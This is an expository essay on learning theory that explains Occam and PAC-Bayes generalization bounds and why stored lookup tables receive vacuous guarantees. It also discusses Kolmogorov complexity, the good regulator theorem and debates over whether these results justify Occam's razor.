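# Occam, compression and PAC-Bayes bounds, and why lookup tables fail on unseen data

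## Lookup tables, held-out data and the argument at issue

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of prediction from examples. Its central problem is to determine when a rule that fits existing data will also fit new data. Theorems called Occam bounds, after William of Ockham's preference for simple explanations, show that a rule that takes few bits to write down and fits enough examples will probably predict new data well. They give no such guarantee for a stored list of the examples. The later PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend these results from single rules to probability distributions over rules.

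These theorems do not settle whether we can infer from good predictions that a compact mechanism produced them, as a toy case shows.

### Two programs for one rule

There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits, where each bit is 0 or 1. Each string's label is its parity, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. Someone draws 10,000 strings uniformly at random, with replacement, and records their labels. Program A counts the ones in a string and returns the remainder after division by two. Program B stores the 10,000 labelled strings. It returns the stored label for any string it has stored and 0 for any other string.

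Both programs answer all 10,000 examples correctly. On newly drawn strings, Program A still makes no errors, but Program B errs about 49.5 per cent of the time, because it holds just under one per cent of all strings and about half of the strings it lacks have parity 1.

Programs A and B are both *predictors* (also called *hypotheses*), which are fixed rules that give an output for every possible input. A predictor's *training error* is the share of the training examples that it gets wrong. Its *true error* is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong, P[h(x) ≠ y], where h is the predictor and (x, y) comes from the same distribution as the training examples. The standard theory assumes that all examples are independent draws from that one distribution, which the learner does not know.

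The learner cannot compute the true error directly, so practitioners estimate it on *held-out data*, which are examples from the same distribution that were not used to choose the predictor. A predictor with true error ε gets k independent held-out examples all right with probability (1 − ε)^k, which is at most e^(−εk). If a predictor makes no mistakes on k such examples, we can therefore conclude that its true error is at most ln(1/δ)/k, and this procedure gives a false bound with probability at most δ. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.46 per cent. The same calculation is not valid on the training examples, because Program B would have scored perfectly on them whatever rule had produced the labels.

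That limit is a simple *generalization bound*, a proved upper limit on true error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data. Theorists call a bound *vacuous* if it is correct but too high to be useful. For example, when two labels are equally common, coin flipping is wrong half the time, so a bound of 50 per cent or more does not show that a classifier beats guessing.

### Length and probability

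Occam bounds measure predictors in bits, using a code that assigns each predictor a string of zeros and ones as its code word. In a *prefix code*, no code word is the beginning of another, so a reader going from left to right knows where each word ends. The words 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, but adding 11 would break it because 110 and 111 begin with 11. The *description length* L(h) of a predictor h is the number of bits in its code word in a prefix code. The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because someone who chose it afterwards could give a one-bit word to whichever table happened to fit.

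The length of a code word corresponds to a probability. If you flip a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, until the flips spell out a code word, a given word of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L. No word begins another, so the same run of flips can't produce two different words, and the probabilities sum to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. For the four words above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Conversely, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, an outcome to which a model assigns probability p can have a code word of roughly log₂(1/p) bits.

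A prefix code over predictors has room for two one-bit codewords or 1,024 ten-bit codewords, so assigning a short codeword to one predictor leaves less room for the others.

### What counts as a lookup table

Program B is a *lookup table*, a predictor that stores input-output pairs separately and returns a default guess for any input it has not stored. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood counts a program as a table if it stores a representation of each pair and answers by searching through them. The program may abbreviate its entries and expand them when it answers, as long as one can still tell which input and output each row represents. Program A has no such rows, so it is not a table by this definition.

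Harwood derives the limit on this abbreviation from the Kraft inequality, in McMillan's more general version, which covers every code that can be decoded in only one way. Suppose the table has N cells, counting both inputs and outputs, and one entry fills m of them. The code that makes the table shortest gives that entry a codeword of log(N/m) bits, so common entries get short codewords. For Program B this comes to about 14 bits for each input and 2 for each label, or 16 bits a row, compared with 21 bits for plain storage. Harwood leaves out the search routine and the machinery for coding and decoding, which would add to the total.

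The calculation assumes that every cell gets its own code word. Sorting the inputs and storing only the gaps between neighbours could shorten Program B to roughly nine bits a row. But with either encoding, the table grows with the number of examples while Program A stays the same length, and the argument from length depends only on that difference, not on the exact figure.

Many programs combine calculation with lookup. One of Harwood's examples is a program that squares the last digit of a whole number by computing the remainder after division by ten and then finding its square in a ten-row table. Harwood classes this as computing the function, since a program of fixed length gets every input right and the remainder step captures something about the function itself. One commenter on the post saw a spectrum from direct calculation to lookup. Another thought that almost all real programs mix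 the two, so *which* algorithm a program runs matters more than whether it is a table. Harwood agreed that programs mix them but held that one can still separate the tabular part from the rest. That is easy enough in a program that a person wrote but much harder in a trained neural network, where nobody has marked which of the stored numbers belong to which row.

### From good behaviour to an internal model

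If two programs give the same answers on every input people have tried, it may not matter which one is running for those inputs, but it does matter for untried ones. Harwood points out that a finite table must fail somewhere on any function with more possible inputs than the table has rows. Knowing a program's mechanism therefore helps predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length, say an hour, and looks up each of its replies. The machine would converse like a person, but Block held that it would have no intelligence at all. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour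 instead of its processing.

Unlike Program B, Block's table is complete, because it has an entry for everything an interlocutor could type in the time allowed. A complete parity table would have 1,048,576 rows and no errors, so no test of its answers could distinguish it from Program A.

The best-known attempt to infer an internal model from good behaviour is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). In their setting, a system has a varying state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the outcome Z depends on both. At an airport, S might be the positions of the aircraft and R the instructions from the control tower. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of Z, which roughly means that it keeps the outcome as predictable as possible.

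The proof is short. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the action whose outcome is already more common would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so one action per state is enough. The simplest optimal regulator is thus a mapping from states to actions, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They accepted that some optimal regulators are not models, but only because those regulators are needlessly complex. They also concluded that the brain, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by modelling its environment.

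Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, found this notion of a model nearly empty. The proof gives the regulator direct access to the state, so a regulator that copied S to its output would qualify. This can be fixed by letting the regulator see only data from which the state can be deduced. Even then, Wentworth argued, the theorem shows that the best regulator is *equivalent* to one that reconstructs the state, not that it reconstructs the state internally. Lookup tables show how large this difference is, because a table that lists an action for each state is a mapping from states to actions, and so is a model by Conant and Ashby's definition.

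Wentworth's own version adds a bottleneck. The regulator receives data X, stores a summary M, and only later receives data Y, which determine its task. M should hold as little information as possible, and the tasks vary enough that any two different states of knowledge about the system's state S require different behaviour under some Y. An optimal regulator must then store in M exactly the probabilities of the system's states given X, in some encoding. This is a much stronger conclusion about what the regulator retains, but it leaves open how the regulator gets from X to M, which it could do with a lookup table.

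Wentworth named the wider programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem is a result about the internal structure of the agents that a selection process, such as evolution or machine-learning training, will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth listed the good regulator theorem as an existing example, and other researchers have since proved stronger ones.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) asks when robustly good performance by a policy (a rule for choosing actions based on observations) implies an agent-like structure with a world model and a planner. Lookup tables are the standard counterexample, because for any policy that performs well, a giant table could exist that performs identically. Altair proposed excluding such tables by capping description length. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations,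 and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. With two possible observations per step, 20 steps already require about a million rows. Altair's alternative was to test policies in a larger class of environments, where a finite table would not have enough rows. The post offers a framework for a theorem linking performance to structure, but not yet a conjecture or a proof.

### The argument in four premises

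Altair's two remedies have close counterparts in learning theory, namely description length and held-out data. Put together, they suggest an argument from test scores to mechanism:

1. High accuracy on held-out data shows that a predictor has low true error.
2. Low true error shows that the predictor has a short description.
3. A short description excludes a lookup table.
4. What is not a lookup table contains a model of the process behind the data.

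"Model" here has to mean *model-like structure*, parts of the predictor that represent the process behind the data and that it uses to compute its outputs. Program A's running count of ones is a very small example. This definition requires more than Conant and Ashby's mapping.

The inference from held-out accuracy to true error is statistical and depends on the held-out examples being independent draws that nobody used to choose the predictor. The complete parity table poses a problem for the next inference, from low true error to a short description, because the table has no error but takes more than a million bits to store. A defender can answer that no learner could have filled in that table from 10,000 examples. This reply narrows the premise from all accurate predictors to those that learners actually arrive at from limited data.

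Premise 3 depends on whether the description is of a program or of the input-output function it computes. The complete table and Program A give the same output for every input, so a code for functions would assign them the same code word, whereas a code for programs could assign them different ones. On premise 4, Harwood cautions that a program too short to be a table need not compute the function an observer has in mind. It may compute another function that agrees with the first on every input tested so far.

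Premise 2 goes from low true error to a short description, but learning theorists have proved the converse. In the form that Goldberg and colleagues present, if a learner picks a predictor that has a description of at most ℓ bits and fits all n independent examples, its true error is probably small, provided that n is large enough in proportion to ℓ. The theorem leaves open whether a predictor with a long description is accurate, so premise 2 needs its own argument.

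## Why a short description guarantees generalization

If someone writes down a predictor before seeing any data, the training examples can serve as held-out data for it. If its true error is above ε, it fits all n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. When ε is 1 per cent and n is 1,000, that probability is at most about 1 in 23,000.

But a learner usually searches many predictors and keeps one that fits. Among a million predictors that each err 1 per cent of the time, we should expect about 43 to fit all 1,000 examples by luck. Any guarantee for the predictor the learner chooses must therefore account for the number of candidates, and description length gives a way to count them.

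### Sharing out the probability of failure

Suppose we accept a probability δ that our bound is false. We give each predictor h a share of this probability, δ · 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the description length of h. The shares sum to at most δ by the Kraft inequality.

Next we find the error level ε at which a lucky fit by h is no more probable than its share. Since (1 − ε)^n is at most e^(−εn), it is enough to solve

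e^(−εn) = δ · 2^(−L(h)),

and taking logarithms gives ε = (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. Each predictor has its own level, which is higher for longer descriptions.

The last step is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the events are lucky fits by predictors whose true error is above their own level. Their probabilities sum to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor that fits all n examples satisfies

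true error of h ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This is the Occam bound. It holds for all predictors at once, so it holds for the one the learner picks, whatever search method the learner used.

For a 500-bit predictor that fits 10,000 examples, with δ = 0.05, the length contributes 500 × 0.693 = 346.6 and the confidence term contributes ln 20 = 3.0. Dividing the total by 10,000 gives a true error of at most about 3.5 per cent. Raising the confidence by lowering δ to one in a million increases the bound only to 3.6 per cent. Length has a larger effect, since a learner needs about 69 more examples for every added bit to keep the bound at 1 per cent.

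### Predictors that make some mistakes

Most useful predictors get some training examples wrong. For these the proof needs a different estimate of luck, known as Hoeffding's inequality: the probability that a fixed predictor's true error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Giving out the same shares of δ leads to

true error ≤ training error + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

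For the 500-bit predictor, the penalty is now 13.2 percentage points, so a training error of 2 per cent gives a bound of 15.2 per cent. Much of that increase comes from the square-root formula, which is an approximation. It ignores the fact that the number of mistakes varies less from sample to sample when the true error is close to zero, as Langford (2005) explains in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. A sharper version, which uses relative entropy to measure the gap between training error and true error, gives the same predictor a bound of about 8.1 per cent.

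Langford also tried the Occam bound on decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests. The code for a tree recorded the choices the learning algorithm made ("second choice, third choice, first choice"). The bounds were never vacuous on a collection of standard data sets. On some of the smaller sets, they were better than the bounds from holding out a fifth of the data, because all the examples could be used for training.

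Langford showed that no proof can give a much better bound from the same facts. For any finite set of predictors whose shares add up to δ, he constructs a learning problem in which a fair coin decides the label. The input has one bit for each predictor, and each predictor outputs its own bit. Each bit disagrees with the label, independently of the others, with probability equal to its predictor's bound. On this problem, some predictor's true error reaches or exceeds its bound with probability at least δ − δ². For δ = 0.05 that is 4.75 per cent, while the theorem's upper limit is 5 per cent.

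The construction works because the lucky fits are independent, so the probability of at least one is very nearly the sum of their individual probabilities. If lucky fits overlap, a tighter bound is possible. In the extreme case, all the predictors are the same predictor under different names, and the bound for held-out data applies with no penalty for description length. Using such overlap requires knowing more than the code, the sample size and the training error.

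### Occam algorithms

The theorem goes back to *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987), which used the framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, now called PAC learning. A PAC learner for a class of target rules must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a predictor with true error at most ε, whichever rule in the class produced the labels and whatever the distribution of inputs. The learner is efficient if the number of examples it needs and its running time grow only polynomially as the task gets harder.

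Blumer and colleagues showed that anyone who can quickly find a nearly shortest predictor that fits the data has an efficient PAC learner. According to *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025), they did not require the very shortest predictor because finding it is NP-hard for some classes, such as finite automata. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge range of other problems that researchers believe to be intractable.

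A textbook chapter by Kearns and Vazirani (1994), also called *Occam's Razor*, gives the standard definition. Let the inputs have d bits and let s be the length of the target rule's shortest description. An *Occam algorithm* takes n labelled examples and returns a predictor that fits all of them and has length at most

(d · s)^α · n^β,

where α is at least 0 and β is at least 0 but less than 1. The condition on β rules out storing the sample in a table, whose length grows in proportion to n. With β below 1, length divided by n shrinks towards zero, and the Occam bound shrinks with it. The rate can be very slow, because the number of examples needed can grow as (1/ε)^(1/(1−β)). At β = 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many examples, but at β = 0.9 it takes 1,024 times as many.

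Kearns and Vazirani illustrate the idea with rules such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0". The learner begins with every possible condition and deletes each one that a positive example violates. Each of the d input bits must be 1, must be 0 or does not matter, so there are about 3^d possible rules. For 20-bit inputs, 32 bits are enough to specify any rule. About 2,500 examples then guarantee a true error of at most 1 per cent at δ = 0.05, although there are over a million possible inputs. If the true rule uses only a few bits, a further step can remove most of the surplus conditions. The number of examples needed then depends mainly on how many bits the rule uses and only logarithmically on d.

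Premise 2 goes from low true error to a short description, so it matters whether the converse also holds. Board and Pitt (1990) proved a partial converse, that for many classes an Occam algorithm exists if an efficient PAC learner does. Their definitions differed in detail from the usual ones, but Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, showed that Board and Pitt's model of learning is equivalent to the common ones.

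Li, Tromp and Vitányi (2003), in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, give an easy-to-follow version of the proof. They treat the n examples as if no others existed and train the PAC learner on random draws from them. The learner returns a predictor that is wrong on only a small fraction of the n examples. Adding those to the predictor as a list of exceptions makes it fit all n. Describing the result takes only the examples used in training and the exceptions, which together can be far fewer than n.

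The resulting predictor is a learned rule with a small lookup table attached. The theorem shows that it is possible to build a compressed predictor for any learnable class of this kind. It does not show that an accurate predictor we already have is short, so it supports only a weaker version of premise 2, about what is possible for a class.

Some classes have no compact way to add exceptions. For these, Li and colleagues train three predictors, the second with extra weight on the first one's mistakes and the third on the mistakes of the other two. At most one of the three is wrong on any example in the sample, so a majority vote fits the whole sample. This extends the converse to threshold circuits, which Goldberg and colleagues describe as a discrete analogue of neural networks.

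### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

So far L(h) has depended on a code that somebody chose. *Kolmogorov complexity* is an attempt to remove that choice. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings of a million random bits have no program much shorter than themselves. If the programs form a prefix code, this length can replace L(h) in the Occam bound.

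No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose one could. Then we could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program needs a fixed amount of code plus about 20 bits to specify the number one million. If its total length is under a million bits, it prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, replacing a million with a large enough number produces the same contradiction. Testing every short program in turn doesn't work either, because some programs run forever and no general method identifies them all.

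A time limit removes that obstacle, because one can run every short program for a set number of steps. But Goldberg and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm can solve the time-limited problem if secure cryptography exists. The bound is still usable, because any short description that someone finds gives an upper limit on the complexity and therefore a valid, if looser, guarantee.

Li and colleagues restated Occam's theorem with Kolmogorov complexity and called the result independent of representation. They also measured the predictor's length *given the target rule*. The proof permits this because the target is fixed before sampling, even though the learner doesn't know it. In one case, the target is a rule made up of conditions such as "bit 3 is 1" and mentions nearly all d bits. The simple deletion algorithm returns the target plus at most a few surplus conditions, so its output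 has a very short description given the target. This reduces the required number of examples from the order of d/ε to the order of √d/ε.

This independence holds only up to a constant, however. Two universal programming languages give lengths that differ by at most the size of a translator between them. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, switching languages can move the bound by 1,000 × 0.693/n. That is 6.9 percentage points with 10,000 examples, twice the whole bound in the 500-bit example, but it is negligible with ten million. The constant also has no upper limit across all languages. Sterkenburg (2024) points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that for any rule that is simple in one language, we can design another language in which it is complex.

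### Does the theorem support Occam's razor?

The quantity 2^(−L(h)) is the share of the permitted failure probability assigned to rule h, and the proof holds even if every short rule is wrong. The theorem therefore does not show that simple rules are more likely to be true. If every short rule were wrong, short rules would seldom fit a large sample, and the learner would get no useful guarantee.

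Even for a rule that does fit, δ is a probability about samples not yet drawn. Sterkenburg's follow-up paper on regularization (2025) warns against converting it directly into a probability that the rule chosen from this particular sample is accurate. One way to take the further step needed, in the style of the statistician R. A. Fisher, is to argue that either the rule is accurate or something very improbable has happened, and to dismiss the second possibility.

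Shalizi (2010) argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that the proof does not depend on simplicity. The guarantee holds for short rules because there are few of them, and it would hold for any equally small set. As an example, Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no greater than n. For m = 5 the serial number already has 2,185 digits, so most of these rules should be very long programs. Yet for n = 10,000 there are only 1,229 of them, and if one fits all 10,000 examples, its true error is at most about 0.1 per cent at δ = 0.05.

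A defender of description length can reply that fixing such a set gives its members short names. A code that lists the 1,229 rules needs only 11 bits for each, and the Occam bound then gives almost exactly Shalizi's figure. These rules are also short in an ordinary programming language, since a program can compute the serial number from m and then decode the rule. But in another of Shalizi's cases, a random set with the same density as the primes, the members have short names only in a code with the list built in.

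The reply preserves the link between length and generalization, but it changes the meaning of "short" to having a short name in a code chosen in advance. This may have nothing to do with what a scientist would call simple. Even a giant lookup table can be short in this sense, as long as someone fixed its entries and its name before drawing the sample.

Shalizi adds that Occam's razor concerns truth, whereas the theorem concerns prediction. A model known to be false may predict better than the correct one if there is too little data to fit the correct one well.

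Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, raised a similar objection by proving a parallel theorem for learners that prefer *complex* rules. Herrmann argued that if the original theorem justifies Occam's razor, this one justifies the opposite principle. Keinath-Esmail and Louis answered that such "Anti-Occam" algorithms are not properly defined, because one function can have infinitely many descriptions of ever greater length, so there is no most complex description to start from. Shalizi disagreed, arguing that the algorithms are well defined but depend on the representation, as the original Occam algorithms do.

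Keinath-Esmail and Louis have a better argument, about whether the learner's set of candidate rules contains the target. An Occam algorithm's length limit is never below the target's own length, so the target is always in the set. An arbitrary small set might not contain it. If we try to ensure that complex targets are included by admitting every rule above a certain length, the set becomes huge. For 20-bit inputs, it would contain nearly all of the 2^1,048,576 possible labellings. The theorem would then require about 73 million examples to guarantee 1 per cent error, although only 1,048,576 different inputs exist.

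This gives a practical reason to search from short to long, which is all Keinath-Esmail and Louis claim. They grant that any other ordering with a definite starting point could work. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not justify the razor as a guide to truth, and they regard the remarks about it in the 1987 paper as "decorative prose".

The search also succeeds only if the target's description is short enough for the data available. At most 2^500 of those labellings can have code words of 500 bits or fewer, a tiny fraction of the total. Averaged over all labellings, no learner does better than guessing on unseen inputs (the no-free-lunch theorem). A preference for short rules therefore helps only where the labels have regularity that the chosen code can express briefly.

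Sterkenburg accepts most of these objections but still finds a justification for simplicity, by measuring the simplicity of classes of rules instead of single rules. The measure is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3. Sine curves of adjustable frequency have infinite VC dimension, although a single number specifies each curve. The VC dimension does not depend on how anyone writes the rules down, so it avoids the problem of language, at least as long as the description of the inputs stays fixed.

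According to a central theorem of learning theory, a learner can be sure of coming close to the best rule in a class, whatever the distribution, only if the class has finite VC dimension. The lower the dimension, the fewer examples the learner needs. Sterkenburg argues that someone who wants this guarantee should therefore express what they already believe about a problem in as simple a class as those beliefs allow, without having to assume that the truth is simple. The class still has to reflect those beliefs, because a class with a single rule has VC dimension 0 and the learner is certain to find its best rule, but that rule may be useless.

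The follow-up paper extends the argument to trading accuracy on the sample for simplicity. A learner ranks several classes in advance and minimises the sum of training error and a penalty for the complexity of the class. The square-root form of the Occam bound gives a similar trade-off. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 15.2 per cent for a 500-bit predictor with 2 per cent training error and 41.6 per cent for a 5,000-bit predictor with no training errors. A learner that minimises this bound picks the shorter predictor despite its training errors. A different code, also fixed in advance, could reverse the two lengths, and the learner would then pick the other predictor.

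## Why a lookup table gets a vacuous guarantee

A lookup table built from the training examples makes no mistakes on them, so its Occam bound depends only on its length. That length grows with the number of examples, which keeps the bound vacuous.

### Counting the labellings

Suppose a table stores a label of 0 or 1 for each of n inputs. There are 2^n possible labellings. By the Kraft inequality, a prefix code has at most 2^(n−k) code words of n − k bits or fewer, so at most one labelling in 2^k has a description that saves k bits. With 10,000 inputs, fewer than one labelling in a million fits into 9,980 bits. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the same odds against saving more than 20 bits on a run of coin tosses.

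A method that can store any labelling therefore needs at least n bits on average over all labellings. If it uses fewer than n bits for some labellings, it must use more than n for others. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) add the length of the table to the uncertainty that remains about the data. A table removes all uncertainty about the data it stores, but it is as long as the description it replaces, so the total does not shrink.

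In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this limit for every possible classifier. They measured fit by cross-entropy, which is zero for a classifier that gives every correct label probability 1, and ln 2 for one that gives both labels equal probability. On n random binary labels, the cross-entropy is very probably at least ln 2 minus roughly (ln 2)/n times the classifier's length in bits. A classifier that fits 10,000 random labels perfectly must then be close to 10,000 bits long.

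Putting L(h) = n into the Occam bound gives

true error ≤ (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n = ln 2 + ln(1/δ)/n.

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 69 per cent, which is worse than coin flipping. It is this far above 50 per cent because the proof replaces (1 − ε)^n with the slightly larger e^(−εn). Solving the exact equation gives a bound just over 50 per cent, which is still vacuous.

### Paying for the inputs

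The description of a lookup table must include the stored inputs as well as their labels, even though the learner already has the training inputs. A list of 10,000 labels is not a predictor, because it doesn't specify which inputs the labels belong to. The Occam bound requires each code word to specify a complete predictor before anyone draws the data, because its proof uses the probability that a *fixed* predictor fits the sample by luck. The instruction "Give each training input the label it has in the sample" is short, but it produces a different predictor for every sample. The resulting predictor always fits its sample, so the factor (1 − ε)^n does not apply.

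The cheapest way to do this, if all sets of inputs are to cost the same, is to number every possible set and give the number. For 10,000 distinct inputs out of 2^20, that takes about 81,500 bits, or 8.15 bits per input. With one more bit for each label, the table has 9.15 bits per example and its "limit" on true error is 9.15 × 0.693, or about 6.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this figure rules out nothing. (The exact equation gives 99.8 per cent.)

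Program B, the table from the parity example, can be shortened further. It answers 0 for any string it has not stored, so dropping every row labelled 0 would not change its answers. The remaining 5,000 or so strings take about 45,750 bits. This lowers the limit to 3.2, which is still vacuous.

Some data structures can return the right labels without storing the inputs. In the retrieval problem, a structure must return the right value for each of n given inputs but may return anything for other inputs. *Static Retrieval Revisited* (Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum size as n times the number of bits in each value, which is n bits for binary labels. *What if we tried Less Power?* (2023) describes a simple scheme that assigns each input to a random cell in an array and writes the label there if all the inputs in that cell have the same label. Inputs from the other cells go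 into a smaller structure of the same kind. This scheme takes about 2.72 bits per input, and the best schemes need little more than one.

Such a structure provides no way to check whether a given input is stored, so it has no default guess and is not a lookup table in the sense used here. It uses one bit per example, so its Occam limit is again about 69 per cent. Any method that can store every labelling therefore needs bits for the labels, and a table that can also check whether an input is stored needs additional bits for the inputs.

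In some settings, the inputs also really don't need to be encoded. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, imagined sending a column of labels to someone who already has the rest of the data. Blum and Langford (2003), in *PAC-MDL Bounds*, related several standard generalization bounds to the number of bits needed in a similar setup. In transductive learning, where the learner sees the unlabelled inputs in advance, the code can depend on them, as *Error Bounds for Transductive Learning via Compression and Clustering* explains.

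Even if the inputs don't count towards its length, a lookup table still needs one bit for each label, so it doesn't compress the labels. A rule that fits the data perfectly may not compress them either. Quinlan and Rivest give an example with 14 Saturday mornings, each described by its weather and labelled as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. A decision tree with three tests gets all 14 right. Sending the tree takes 18.2 bits and saying that it has no exceptions takes another 5.6, for a total of 23.8 bits, while sending the labels alone takes 14. Quinlan and Rivest concluded that with so little data it was better to ignore the weather and always guess the more common label.

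### What more data does

Suppose Program A, which computes parity, takes 500 bits. Its length stays fixed as the number of examples grows, so its bound falls from 35 per cent with 1,000 examples to 3.5 per cent with 10,000 and 0.35 per cent with 100,000.

Over the same range, the limit for a table that stores every example falls from 8.6 to 6.3 to 4.0 (ignoring repeated inputs, which would shorten the table a little). It falls because a set of inputs that fills more of the domain takes fewer bits per member to specify. But as long as each example adds a row, its label still takes one bit, so the limit can't drop below 0.69. The limit starts much higher in larger domains. If the inputs had 100 bits instead of 20, specifying 10,000 of them would take about 88 bits each, and the limit would be about 62.

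### A rule with a list of exceptions

Many predictors fall between these extremes. Suppose the labels follow parity except on a scattered 1 per cent of strings, where they are reversed. About 100 of 10,000 examples will be exceptions. A learner can fit all the data by adding a list of those strings to Program A and reversing its answer on each.

Naming a string takes 20 bits. One more bit before each entry signals that another entry follows, and a final bit ends the list. The whole predictor takes 500 + 100 × 21 + 1 = 2,601 bits, and its bound is

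(2,601 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 10,000 = 18.1 per cent.

Each exception on the list raises the bound by about 0.15 percentage points. The bound passes 50 per cent at 320 exceptions, when the list covers only 3.2 per cent of the sample.

The learner could also leave out the exceptions and accept a training error of 1 per cent. The relative-entropy version of the Occam bound then gives 6.2 per cent, about a third of the bound for the perfect fit. But the longer predictor is slightly more accurate. Its list corrects 100 of Program A's errors, out of more than a million strings in total, which lowers the true error from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

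Whether the bound keeps falling with more data depends on how fast the list of exceptions grows. If 1 per cent of the examples are always exceptions, the list takes 0.21 bits per example and the bound levels off near 15 per cent for as long as few inputs repeat. Board and Pitt's method of turning a learner into an Occam algorithm, described in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, avoids this. It runs the learner with a target error of n^(−1/(k+1)), where n is the number of examples and k is a constant that depends on the learner, and then lists the remaining mistakes. In the most favourable case, k = 1, this allows 100 exceptions in 10,000 examples and 1,000 in a million. If the rule still takes 500 bits, the bound falls from 18.1 to 1.5 per cent. A predictor can therefore contain an ever-growing table and keep a useful guarantee, provided that the table grows more slowly than the sample.

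### What a vacuous bound leaves open

A predictor can do well even when its bound is vacuous. If 5 per cent of strings have reversed labels instead of 1 per cent, the list has about 500 entries and the error bound is 76 per cent. The predictor is still right on slightly more than 95 per cent of fresh examples.

The gap between the guarantee and the true error is widest for a complete table. Suppose somebody lists the parity of all 1,048,576 strings in numerical order, so that each label's position identifies its string. The table takes 1,048,576 bits and has a true error of zero. It fits all 10,000 examples it is tested on, but the Occam formula gives an error limit of about 73, or 7,300 per cent.

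No learner could fill in this table from 10,000 examples, because seeing every string at least once takes about 15.1 million on average. With that many examples, the bound is 4.8 per cent if the code lists only the labels, in order. In the plainer code that Kearns and Vazirani describe in *Occam's Razor*, each row records its input as well as its label and takes 21 bits, so the bound for the same table and data is just over 100 per cent. If somebody had reserved a one-bit code word for the parity table before sampling, 10,000 examples would have been enough for a bound of 0.04 per cent, in line with Shalizi's argument about small sets of candidates. Whether a guarantee is vacuous therefore depends on the predictor, the code and the sample size together.

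Kearns and Vazirani remark that one would "certainly not expect" predictive power from a stored sample with an arbitrary default answer. That expectation is sensible, but it requires an assumption about the labels of the unstored inputs, and the counting argument makes none. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that the theorem's conclusion then applies to every learning algorithm, including one that outputs Program A, so the theorem gives no particular reason to distrust tables.

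The assumption that labels are drawn uniformly at random also describes real tasks poorly. Goldblum and colleagues point out that under it, 0 and 1 would still be equally likely to come next after a million ones. They used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard image collections and of most of the tabular data sets they tried, and the savings were far too large for uniformly random labels.

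A predictor with a vacuous bound may still have a proof of good performance, since other information can greatly improve on the Occam bound, as Langford notes. One can verify the complete parity table by checking every row. The predictor with 500 exceptions can be tested on 1,000 held-out examples. If it gets 50 of them wrong, Hoeffding's inequality limits its true error to 8.9 per cent at δ = 0.05, however long its description is. Program B would make roughly 495 mistakes on the same test, which is direct evidence of the failure that its length alone could not establish.

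## What a table can score on held-out data

The limit of 8.9 per cent for the predictor with 500 exceptions comes from the *test-set bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m held-out examples,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. The bound is the square-root form of the Occam bound without the description length, which is not needed because the learner chooses one predictor before seeing the examples.

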